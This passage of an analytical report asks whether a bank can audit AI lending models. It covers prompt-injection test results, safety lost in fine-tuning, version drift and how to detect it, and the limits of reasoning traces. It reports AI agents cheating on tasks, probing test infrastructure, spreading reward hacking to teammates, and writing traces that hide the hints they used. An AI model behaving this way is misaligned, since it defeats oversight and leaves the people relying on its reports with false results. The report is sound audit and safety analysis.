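Small differences in the table mean little, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between top and bottom is far too large to be due to chance, and a deployer choosing a model to run unattended would want to know about it. The two worst results came from closed commercial models, so public testing evidently exposes faults but doesn't guarantee that the developer has fixed them.

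Outsiders can test popular open-weight models too, so shared scrutiny does not always favour renting. A bank that runs one of these models unmodified can use the public results and has full access to the weights. But open-weight models did much worse than closed ones at resisting prompt injection, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the tracker. There was a 94.3% chance that at least one of 15 different attacks would succeed against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The figure was 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a relative of the model on which Harvey built Tenet, and 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Speaking about companies that host such models themselves, Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter said, "You want to know there is reasonable alignment in there by default."

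The outside testing may not be fully independent or thorough. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but Faisal notes that it also sells private tests to AI developers. Huo (2026) reports wider questions about evaluators' independence and the state of their science in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Brundage and colleagues write that when a test requires confidential information, the developer can influence the test's timing and scope and what the evaluator publishes.

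Frontier AI companies committed in September to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo, which tests models for hidden goals and hopes to do this work itself, warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or the companies ignore their findings. A bank that trains a model for its own use would have to set up such an arrangement itself.

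### From a general model to a particular deployment

Public results describe a general model in someone else's test, without the bank's own prompt, tools and documents.

Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested how much instructions alone affect cheating. He gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and checked all 1,518 resulting records. The cheating rate was 33.0% without any warning and 8.5% when the instructions listed the forbidden methods and said that cheating would mean automatic failure. But four models cheated more when warned, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's own infrastructure. A deployer therefore can't assume that adding a sensible-looking warning to its prompt will help.

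Other agents can influence an agent's behaviour even more. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat. In networks of 256 agents, the cheating rate was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. If the bank has several agents pass loan files to one another, a low cheating score for a single agent may be a poor guide to how the team will behave.

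So the bank needs both kinds of evidence. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations, so the bank has good reason to check whether its agents verify an applicant's income or just fill in the box. Only the bank's own tests can show how often the agents skip the check, because Gray Swan's scenarios contain no loan applications.

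### When fine-tuning undoes earlier tests

Public results become a weaker guide once the deployer fine-tunes the model, because fine-tuning can change behaviour unrelated to the task. In 2023, Qi and others fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 model on harmless general instructions and found that both then gave harmful answers more often.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, examined the effect more systematically. They fine-tuned two small open-weight models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on two sets of 14,624 harmless questions and answers, with all safety-related questions removed. They repeated each training run with five random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance elements of training, and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. They sent each saved version 440 unsafe requests. Fine-tuning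 made the models substantially more likely to comply in every case.

To find out why, Fraser and colleagues trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions. This did much less harm, which suggests that the new material caused the harm, rather than the training process itself.

The size of the effect also depended on the random seed. After four passes through one dataset, Llama complied with 73% of the unsafe requests under one seed and 82% under another. A bank that retrains its model on the same data therefore can't reuse its old test results, even if it changes nothing else.

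A later study by a team that included three of the same researchers complicates this finding. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets and asked them 1,840 unsafe questions. Safety usually fell during the first two passes through the data and then recovered. By the end, two models with eight billion parameters were about as safe as before, a third model had become safer, and only Llama 3.2 1B, the one model used in both studies, had become more harmful on average.

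The studies measured different things, which may explain part of the disagreement. Fraser and colleagues counted how often a model complied, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues, who found that the two measures correlate poorly, mainly counted how often an automated judge called the answer harmful. Models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered an unsafe question with a single letter, and the judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. An automated judge could similarly misclassify the answers of a lending model that has learned to say only "approve" or "refuse", so someone should read a sample of them.

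Medical models provide more realistic examples. *SafeTune* (2026), a paper about software for finding and repairing this kind of damage, describes a clinical assistant trained on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. After training, its refusal rate on one standard set of harmful requests fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, while its score on medical questions fell only from 52.5% to 50.6%. A deployer that tested only the medical skill would have missed the change in refusals. Medical training does not always reduce safety. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared published medical models with the general models they came from, and found that the UltraMedical models had become consistently safer while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe had become less safe.

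A model can also generalise bad behaviour from its training examples to other tasks. The forum post *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes training GPT-4.1 to cheat on tasks where cheating did little harm. The model's rate of cheating on tasks where cheating required serious harm then rose from 28% to 78%. The bank's examples might include files in which a hurried loan officer skipped the income check, and the model could learn other bad behaviour from them besides skipping income checks. GPT-4.1 is a closed model, so a deployer that pays a provider for fine-tuning runs this risk too.

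Most of these experiments measured whether a model refuses harmful requests, and none measured unfair lending. Refusal matters a great deal for a public chatbot but less for a system that reads only loan applications. Still, the results give the bank good reason to rerun both its general safety tests and its lending tests after fine-tuning, and to treat the original model's public scores as out of date.

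A deployer that holds the weights can try to repair the model. With the clinical assistant, one method of adjusting the weights brought the refusal rate back up to 72.0% in 2.9 seconds and left the medical score at 50.0%. The same method, applied at full strength without tuning, cut the refusal rate to 13.5% and the medical score to 20.7%.

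## Version drift: whether the audited system is still the one in use

A bank that fine-tunes its own model knows that its old test results are out of date, but a bank that rents a model may not, because the provider can change the system behind the API without changing the model's name. Such a change is called version drift. If it happens between March and June, the March audit describes a system that the bank no longer uses to process applications. The third premise of the case for building in-house is that ownership prevents this.

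### What an audit finding refers to

Auditors of ordinary software can identify the exact file they examined by recording its hash, a short string calculated from the file's contents. If the hash is different later, the file has changed.

In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) argue that hosted AI systems lack a property they call referential stability. A model name is referentially stable if it refers to the same configuration every time someone uses it within a stated context, which can be a period, a country, a group of users or a combination of these. A name can be stable for an afternoon but not over a year, and it can refer to different configurations for customers in Paris and Chicago on the same day.

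An audit finding therefore contains two claims. For the bank, these might be that the configuration it tested treated men and women alike, and that the name it calls still leads to that configuration. Ristea and Mavroudis call a finding bound if the second claim holds wherever people rely on the finding, and unbound otherwise. An unbound finding may still be true, but the bank can't show that it describes the system in use.

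A configuration includes everything that could materially affect the behaviour under test. With a rented model, the provider can change at least four layers of it:

- The weights, by training the model further and replacing the old version.
- The system prompt, if the provider adds its own instructions to the customer's.
- The provider's own filters.
- The serving software and hardware, which can produce different results from the same weights.

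### Two versions of GPT-4 in 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) found early evidence of large changes in GPT-4. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, they put the same questions to its March and June 2023 versions. In one test, they gave each version 50 easy programming problems, asked for code only, and submitted the replies unedited to LeetCode, a website that checks solutions automatically. LeetCode accepted 52% of the March version's replies and 10% of the June version's.

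The June version had started to put formatting marks before and after its code, which make a chat window display code neatly but stopped the code from running. Once Chen and colleagues removed everything that wasn't code, the June version passed 70% of the problems and the March version still passed 52%, so the June version had not become worse at programming. A bank could have the same problem if its software expects only the word "approve" or "refuse" and the model starts adding an explanation.

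Sources disagree about whether this counts as drift. Chishti and colleagues write that the fall happened "without any version change". In the original paper, however, Chen and colleagues queried two versions that OpenAI offered as separate dated snapshots. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* also notes that the versions were explicitly different. The experiment therefore measured what happens when a customer moves from one version to the next. It did not detect OpenAI changing a model it had promised to keep fixed.

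The comparison does show that many answers can change while average accuracy stays fairly steady. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. A new version of a lending model could likewise refuse the same share of applicants as before, but refuse different people.

GPT-4 also answered 21% of a set of sensitive questions in March and 5% in June. Chen and colleagues thought OpenAI had probably added a stronger safety layer, but new weights could have had the same effect.

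### Changes under one name

A clearer case of drift came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this behaviour to several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

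OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Within a week, the name GPT-4o had referred to the old weights, the new weights, the new weights with a different prompt, and the old weights again.

OpenAI's tests before release had mostly looked good, and the users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. It did not announce the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. The account is about ChatGPT, so a bank that called a dated version of GPT-4o over the API was probably unaffected.

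Anthropic's faults later that year did reach API customers, and they came from the serving layer. InfoQ (2025) summarises Anthropic's account of three that overlapped. A routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August. Misconfigured servers corrupted the output of Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September, and the output of two larger models for part of that time. A bug in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip, interfered with Claude Haiku 3.5's choice of tokens for almost two weeks.

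Anthropic runs its models on several kinds of chip, so the faults produced different symptoms in different places, and users' complaints did not point to one cause. Anthropic's status notice *Model output quality* (2025) reported on 12 September that the company had found the causes and put mitigations in place. Some users may have suspected that Anthropic was saving money, but the company replied that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load (quoted in Willison, 2025). The motive makes little difference for an audit, because a bank that had chosen its model by exact name and tested it in July could have received corrupted answers from the same weights in late August.

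In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three mistakes in yet another layer, the software around the model. They affected Claude Code, its coding agent, and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the dates:

| Change | In effect | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Less intelligent answers |
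| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
| Prompt instruction limiting most final answers to 100 words | 16 to 20 April | Worse code |

The prompt instruction passed several weeks of internal tests. Anthropic found the harm only when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran broader tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the weights and the API had not changed. A deployer that called the same models through the API, with its own prompt and agent software, would have noticed nothing, while one that rented the whole agent would have had all three problems. Bringing the runtime in-house, as Harvey did, can therefore prevent some drift even while the model stays with the provider.

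These incidents cast some doubt on the third premise, because OpenAI and Anthropic own every layer of their systems. Ownership let them restore an earlier version or remove a line of the prompt once they understood the problem, but it did much less to help them notice the problem. Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause of the reasoning bug, which had already passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. A bank that runs its own model has to maintain similar software, usually with far fewer engineers.

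### Detecting a change from log probabilities

A customer who can't see the layers can still check whether the outputs have changed. Repeating a large test is an expensive way to do this. One project that ran a standard set of tests on five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* presents a much cheaper method, which needs only one token of output at a time:

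1. Send the model the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Repeat this several times, because even an unchanged model returns slightly different numbers each time.
2. Do the same at a later date.
3. Average each token's log probability over the first set of replies and again over the second. If a token is missing from a reply, use the lowest log probability in that reply, since the true value cannot be higher.
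4. Calculate the distance *S* between the two sets.
5. Check with a permutation test whether chance could explain a distance that large.

The distance is the average gap between the two sets of averages:

*S* = (1/*n*) × Σ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

Here *n* is the number of different tokens, *a*ᵢ is the average log probability of token *i* in the first set, and *b*ᵢ is its average in the second.

The permutation test pools all the replies, repeatedly deals them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculates the distance *S* each time. The *p*-value is the share of shuffles that produce a distance at least as large as the real one. If the model has not changed, the dates of the replies should not matter, so shuffling should often produce a similar distance. A *p*-value below a limit chosen in advance, such as 5%, is evidence that the model has changed.

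Suppose the bank collects four replies in March and four in June, and only two tokens appear in them:

| Token | March replies | March average | June replies | June average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It" | −0.48, −0.50, −0.50, −0.52 | −0.50 | −0.68, −0.70, −0.70, −0.72 | −0.70 | 0.20 |
| "The" | −1.58, −1.60, −1.60, −1.62 | −1.60 | −1.28, −1.30, −1.30, −1.32 | −1.30 | 0.30 |

The distance *S* is (0.20 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.25. There are 70 ways to divide eight replies into two labelled groups of four. Only the real division and the same division with its labels swapped give a distance of 0.25, because every other division mixes March and June replies, which brings the averages closer together. The *p*-value is therefore 2/70, or about 2.9%, and the bank can conclude that something has changed. With three replies from each month, there would be only 20 divisions, and the *p*-value could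 not fall below 10% however large the distance.

Most changes to a model alter all of its weights and so shift its probabilities everywhere, even for an input like the letter "x" that has nothing to do with lending. In experiments on five small open-weight models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example. It was less sensitive to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources and alters the weights much less. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking a model every hour for a year would cost $0.14, compared with $332 for repeating a test of 100 algebra questions.

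A positive result doesn't show what changed or whether it matters to an applicant. A negative one can miss changes too. If the provider adds a filter that blocks only questions about debt, for example, the reply to "x" may stay exactly the same. The method also requires log probabilities, which most endpoints do not return. (An endpoint is one model as served by one provider.)

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) describes a way to detect model changes from the returned tokens alone. When two tokens are almost equally likely, repeated requests can return either one, even at temperature zero. After a small change to the model, repeated requests tend to return the same one every time. The researchers looked for prompts that produce these near-ties by sending short prompts three times each and keeping those that drew more than one answer. They found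 at least one on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

### What monitoring found

For more than four months in 2025, researchers testing log-probability tracking sent "x" every hour to 189 endpoints run by ten providers, collecting 42.8 endpoint-years of observations in total. They flagged a change only if the distance between two consecutive sets of 24 replies was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average, so they would not have flagged the bank's distance of 0.25.

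They found 37 suspected changes. OpenAI's endpoints had none, and 34 of the 37 were on open-weight models:

| Provider | Endpoints | Endpoint-years | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Microsoft Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Seven others | 152 | 31.5 | 34 | 1.1 |

Open-weight models made up most of the sample, which partly explains their share of the changes, but they also changed more often per year of observation. A published model's weights stay the same in any saved copy, but a hosting company can compress them to save money, change the software that runs them, or load a different file. The deployer can hash the published file but can't find out which file the host is running. Renting an open-weight model from a host may therefore be less stable than renting a closed one from its developer.

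OpenAI's clean record is encouraging but covers only 6.9 endpoint-years. If changes happened independently at a constant rate, that record would still be compatible with a rate of up to about 0.43 a year, or one every 28 months. One of Azure's suspected changes was on GPT-4o, while a dated version of GPT-4o on OpenAI's own API showed none. A test on one company's servers may therefore be weak evidence about the same model on another's.

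The team could not confirm most of its findings, because nobody outside the providers knew when a change had happened. It asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

In the later study, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and saw lasting changes on eight. One change was confirmed because it matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI. On 29 January 2026, the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with seven billion parameters to an entirely different model with 14 billion. A customer who missed the notice would have been using a model it had never tested.

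### Why OpenAI's fingerprints kept changing

A second set of measurements seems to contradict OpenAI's clean record. Some of OpenAI's API responses carry a field called the system fingerprint, which the company says identifies the backend configuration that handled the request. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these fingerprints between 11 March and 10 May 2026, using six model names. Four were pinned versions, which are dated names that OpenAI says will keep pointing to the same model. They sent the same prompt every time from one account, at temperature zero and with a fixed random seed, so any variation had to come from OpenAI's side.

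No model name returned a consistent fingerprint. The pinned versions returned 37, 77, 129 and 163 different fingerprints, and the undated name GPT-4.1 returned 223. No single fingerprint appeared in more than 18.8% of the responses for any name. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that pinned names are not stable references.

Both results can be true, because they come from different months and measure different things. A fingerprint is a label for the serving setup. OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what determines it, but two groups of servers with slightly different software could have different labels but still give nearly identical answers. Log-probability tracking measures the answers. If OpenAI constantly spreads requests over dozens of setups, the small differences between them become part of the endpoint's normal variation and fall below the monitor's high thresholds.

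The fingerprints show that a pinned name does not identify one exact configuration. It is less clear that a pinned name fails the definition of referential stability, because failing it requires *materially* different configurations, and a fingerprint can't show that a difference is material. The fingerprints do carry some information about versions. The undated GPT-4o name shared 121 of its 137 fingerprints with the August 2024 version, which OpenAI's documentation says it pointed to, while the May and November 2024 versions shared none with any other name. But OpenAI has marked the fingerprint field as deprecated and left it out of its newer API, so customers are losing this information too.

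Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites an experiment by Kirgis and others, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same undated API name. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. OpenAI can redirect an undated name to a newer version, so the result does not show that a pinned version would have changed.

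### What self-hosting fixes and what it leaves

A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can calculate the hash of the weights file during the audit and again on the day of a disputed refusal. If the hashes match, the bank knows the weights are the same without having to trust a provider. It can do the same for the system prompt, the credit manual, the filters and the serving software. If it stores all these hashes with each decision, its audit finding is bound in Ristea and Mavroudis's sense. This is an advantage over every form of rental, and it supports the third premise with respect to deliberate changes by other companies.

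The same file can still give different answers. Serving software processes several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can slightly alter the results of the arithmetic, so an application can get slightly different probabilities when the server is busy than when it is quiet. Different chip models also produce small differences. Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, have proposed software that removes the effect of batch size. An owner is free to adopt it, while an API customer depends on the provider to do so.

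For most loan applications, these differences are too small to matter. They matter when "approve" and "refuse" are almost equally likely, because a tiny shift can then reverse the recommendation. Chauvin and colleagues easily found such near-ties on most of the commercial endpoints they searched, although their prompts were meaningless fragments. A bank could look for near-ties by running each application several times, and send those with mixed results to a loan officer.

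The owner's changes are probably the larger risk. If someone updates the credit manual, installs a new driver or shortens the model's reasoning to save money, the hash of the weights stays the same. Kaplan's main experiment shows how much the reasoning setting alone can matter. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful, and tested the resulting models on questions about self-interest, human oversight and harmful requests. With reasoning switched on, a model trained on three-quarters harmful advice was indistinguishable from one trained only on correct advice. When he switched reasoning off without changing the weights, the models behaved steadily worse as the harmful share rose.

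Kaplan induced this change deliberately in one small reasoning model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a lending system. But a bank that audits its model with reasoning on and later turns it off to save money can't assume the audit's findings still hold. Hashes can reveal such a change only if the bank hashes the settings file too, and somebody has to compare the hashes and decide when a difference calls for a new audit.

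### What API customers can do

The simplest precaution is to use a pinned version. A deployer that had stayed on the March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 would not have encountered the June version's formatting marks until it chose to switch. But the provider can still change the servers that run a pinned model, as Anthropic's faults in 2025 show. Pinning also preserves old weaknesses. When Chen and colleagues used a well-known trick to bypass GPT-4's safeguards, the March version answered 78% of their sensitive questions and the June version 31%. An owner who freezes a model for stability also keeps its weaknesses. Pinning is also temporary, because providers eventually retire old versions.

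Before moving to a new version, a deployer can run regression tests, which repeat old tests to check whether anything has become worse. The release rules of Chishti and colleagues apply at this step. In their trial of Anthropic's models, one newer version started wrapping its output in an extra layer of data and another failed tasks that involved processing lists of items, while functions for databases and logins stayed stable. The tests can block an update only if the deployer decides when to adopt it. If the provider changes the system but keeps its name, the tests can at best reveal the change afterwards.

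Regression tests also need a measure of ordinary variation. Kaplan recommends a null test, in which the tester compares two samples from the same unchanged model and expects to find no real difference. Chen and colleagues ran a similar check on a survey of opinions. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers between March and June, but when they ran the same version twice, 2.8% of answers changed in one case and 7.0% in the other. If the bank reruns 1,000 old applications after an update and 60 recommendations change, it can't interpret that number without knowing how many would have changed without the update.

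Chishti and colleagues ran into this difficulty. A database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all their tests one day, and the next day the model's output failed a test for safe encoding. They suspected an unannounced change to Anthropic's infrastructure, but they had used the ordinary web interface with no fixed version, and chance could have produced the same result.

Change notices would spare customers some of this investigation. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates to the models in ChatGPT and to list their known limitations. Together AI told customers in its notice exactly which model had replaced which. A bank could ask for such notices in its contract, with enough warning to run its tests first. But they would cover only the changes a provider knows it is making, so Anthropic could not have warned anyone about a compiler bug it had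 not yet found.

The strongest remedy is attestation by secure hardware. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that commits to the model's weights and settings at startup. The hardware then signs each answer with a key tied to that configuration. An auditor can check the signature to confirm that the answer came from the configuration she tested, without seeing the weights. Any change to the configuration would produce a different attestation report.

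Attestation would give an API customer most of the assurance that a self-hosting bank gets from hashes, but only if the provider cooperates. Ristea and Mavroudis write that running it at commercial scale would take suitable hardware, a lot of engineering and a key management system that does not yet exist for AI. It also does not protect against a provider that controls the whole process and cheats. Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove mathematically that a particular model produced an answer, reduce the need for trust, but one system took several minutes to produce a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model.

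Attestation could also flag too many changes. If OpenAI's fingerprints reflect differences between serving setups, an attested version of GPT-4.1 might produce hundreds of different reports in two months, most of them for changes that affect no one. The bank would have to agree with the provider in advance which differences require a new audit, and test a sample of the setups to check that the other differences are harmless.

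Until attestation is available, outsiders have to infer changes from the model's behaviour. A provider that recognised the test questions could change the model but keep its answers to those questions the same. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest two sets of questions, a public one that anyone can rerun and a private one that the tester replaces regularly. If only the answers to the private questions change, the provider may have adjusted its system to pass the public test.

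## Explanation: accounting for a particular output

A bank that can prove which configuration read an application still has to say why the application failed. The fourth premise of the case for building in-house is that an owner can find the reasons inside the model. Whether that is true depends on what the applicant is asking for, because "explanation" covers at least four things:

| What the bank provides | Question it answers | Does the bank need the weights? |
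|---|---|---|
| A record | What went into the system and what came out? | No |
| A rerun | Would the same system decide the same way again? | Only if the provider has stopped serving the model |
| A causal account | What made the model give this output? | Not for the effect of an input; yes for the internal mechanism |
| Contestable reasons | Which facts counted against the applicant, so that she can correct or dispute them? | No |

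### Records

Any deployer can log the application, the prompt version, the pages fetched from the credit manual, the credit bureau's reply, the model's output and the loan officer's decision. This log is enough to investigate many complaints. For example, if it shows that the bureau returned another person's debts, the bank has found the likely fault without looking inside the model.

With a rented model, the provider holds the rest of the record, including any instructions it added to the prompt, the results of its own filters, details of the servers that handled the request, and usually the full reasoning trace. How long this material exists depends on the data-retention terms. Anthropic keeps chats with its most powerful models for 30 days, while US rules can give a refused applicant 60 days to ask for reasons, so the provider's copy may be gone before the applicant asks.

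OpenAI offers its enterprise customers zero data retention, and Forlini reports that in August it previewed a feature that adds some data storage. Zero retention protects the applicant's privacy but leaves OpenAI with nothing to hand over in a dispute. OpenAI sends these customers the model's reasoning in encrypted form so that they can pass it back with the next request. The bank can archive this text but cannot read it. A deployer that runs the model on its own machines chooses how long to keep everything, but must also protect the archive.

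### Reruns

The applicant generally has five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the US law against discrimination in lending. A bank that archived the model's weights can run her file again if it also kept the prompt, the retrieved pages, the bureau's reply, the settings and the serving software. A bank that used an API can do this only while the provider still serves the model.

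That is rarely five years. Providers' terms in December 2026 were:

| Provider | Notice before retirement | Recent example | Access afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants, possibly two weeks for previews | GPT-5: notice on 11 June 2026, shutdown on 11 December | Dedicated capacity in some cases |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Claude Sonnet 4.5: notice on 30 September 2026, retired on 30 November | One old model, by request |
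| Google, Gemini API | Varies | Gemini 2.5 Pro: notice on 2 November 2026, replaced on 1 December | Requests go to a different model |

The version of GPT-5 that OpenAI is about to shut down dates from August 2025, so it will have lasted 16 months. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14 months. Notice periods can be shorter than the general rule suggests. OpenAI allows itself a faster timeline for safety or compliance reasons, and in October 2026 it gave GPT-4.1 users three months' notice. A version that OpenAI fine-tuned for a customer becomes unavailable when OpenAI shuts down the underlying model.

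Rerunning an old case can also mislead an auditor if the provider has redirected the model's name to a newer model. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, deprecated it eight weeks later, and has since automatically sent requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A bank that reran an old file under the old name would get an answer from a different model than the one that first processed the application. On 18 September, Google wrote that its 2.5 models were not deprecated. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements, Google deprecated two of them on 2 November and began rerouting their traffic on 1 December. An error message would be safer for an auditor, and the May terms of Google Cloud, the company's service for businesses, said that calling a retired model usually produces one.

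Anthropic has gone furthest towards preserving old models. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. This makes it possible to rerun a loan file later, but only if Anthropic agrees to serve the model. So far it has reopened API access to one retired model, Claude Opus 3, for customers who apply. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* doesn't commit to doing the same for other models, and explains that the cost of serving old models rises roughly in proportion to their number.

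Exact reruns are becoming harder, even on models that providers still serve. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* records that the October 2026 version of its API no longer accepts the temperature setting. Google deprecated the same setting in July. A customer can still submit a file 20 times and count the refusals, but can't ask for the single most likely answer.

An API customer can reduce its dependence on old models by testing decisions when they are made. On the day of a refusal, the bank can rerun the file several times, change one fact at a time, and store the results. Once the model is retired, the bank can't test a new change that the applicant's lawyer suggests.

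### Who can read the reasoning trace

A reasoning trace looks like the explanation the applicant wants, but customers of the main commercial APIs generally don't get to read it.

Anthropic returns at most a summary of a model's reasoning, written by a different model. On its current models even the summary is off by default, and Anthropic's *Thinking* states that no display setting returns the original text. Several of these models may also refuse a customer's request to include the reasoning in the answer. McCanna, in *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, read Anthropic's documentation as offering the full text under an enterprise agreement, so a large bank may be able to negotiate for it. Full reasoning used to be standard. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic retired in February 2026, as returning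 its complete reasoning and the Claude 4 models as returning summaries.

OpenAI's API doesn't return the reasoning text either. In *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users explain that customers can request a summary, while gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, shows its full reasoning. Google's API worked similarly in May 2026. *Gemini thinking* describes optional summaries, which can be empty, and an encrypted record that is always present.

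Hidden reasoning can make up most of a model's output. In *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) show a request to OpenAI's o4-mini in which 2,624 of the 2,950 output tokens were reasoning that the customer paid for but couldn't see. They used DeepSeek-R1 to study how long such reasoning usually is, because it is an open-weight model whose full traces anyone can collect.

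A bank that runs an open-weight reasoning model can search a year of full reasoning traces for every mention of part-time work. API customers usually lack these traces, and the summaries they get instead might leave out the one sentence that matters.

### What a trace is worth

A model can write down reasons that did not drive its answer and leave out ones that did. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic, tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a model changed its answer to follow a hint, its reasoning trace should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. In the other 61% of cases, full access to DeepSeek-R1's text would not have shown an auditor that the model had used the hint.

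*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) cites another result from 2026, in which Boppana and others could read a model's final answer from its activations long before the written reasoning revealed it. The model had apparently already reached an answer but kept writing as though it hadn't.

In their own experiments, published in July, they removed the written reasoning altogether. They gave 13 models arithmetic problems, such as multiplying two four-digit numbers, and made them answer at once. In one condition, they first placed the numbers from 1 to 100 between the question and the answer as filler. This sequence was the same for every problem, so it carried no information about any of them. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy still rose from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplication and from 45.8% to 57.0% on chains of five to seven operations. Some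 other models, including GLM-5 and, with this filler, Qwen3-235B, gained little or nothing.

In a second task, Baherwani and colleagues used the system prompt to tell Claude Opus 4.5 to reply "N/A" whenever the correct product was odd, so it had to work out whether the product was odd before writing an answer. Filler raised its success on those cases from 33.5% to 44.5% without lowering its accuracy on the remaining multiplications. Filler made no significant difference with two more complicated rules.

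This shows that models can do useful computation that leaves no sign in their text, but not that they conceal reasons in ordinary use. The tasks were artificial, the gains were small compared with those from written reasoning, and the instruction to reply "N/A" was visible in the prompt. Filler may also help for reasons unrelated to the question, because on one task Qwen3-235B still improved when the researchers stopped the filler from drawing on anything that came before it.

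How much this matters for lending depends on how hard the decision is. Baherwani and colleagues mention an argument by Korbak and others (2025) that models often need to write out their reasoning to solve complex problems, which would make traces most informative on difficult tasks. Refusing an applicant with high debts and a low income may not be hard enough to require written reasoning. The model could settle on "refuse" almost immediately, and the paragraph that follows might be a justification of that decision.

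A trace is therefore much more useful for finding possible bias than for ruling it out. If the model writes that a part-time worker is a poor risk, the bank has a strong lead. The biased medical models discussed earlier were likewise easiest to catch when their reasoning relied openly on the bias. But the bank still has to run its paired applications even if a thousand traces never mention sex.

### What caused this output

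Those paired applications already provide one kind of causal explanation. Suppose the model refuses the applicant in 19 of 20 runs. The bank changes only "part-time" to "full-time" and gets 4 refusals in 20. The bank has shown through queries alone that her working hours made a large difference to the outcome. It hasn't shown that they were the only cause. Raising her income might also have reversed the decision, and two facts can matter together even if neither matters by itself.

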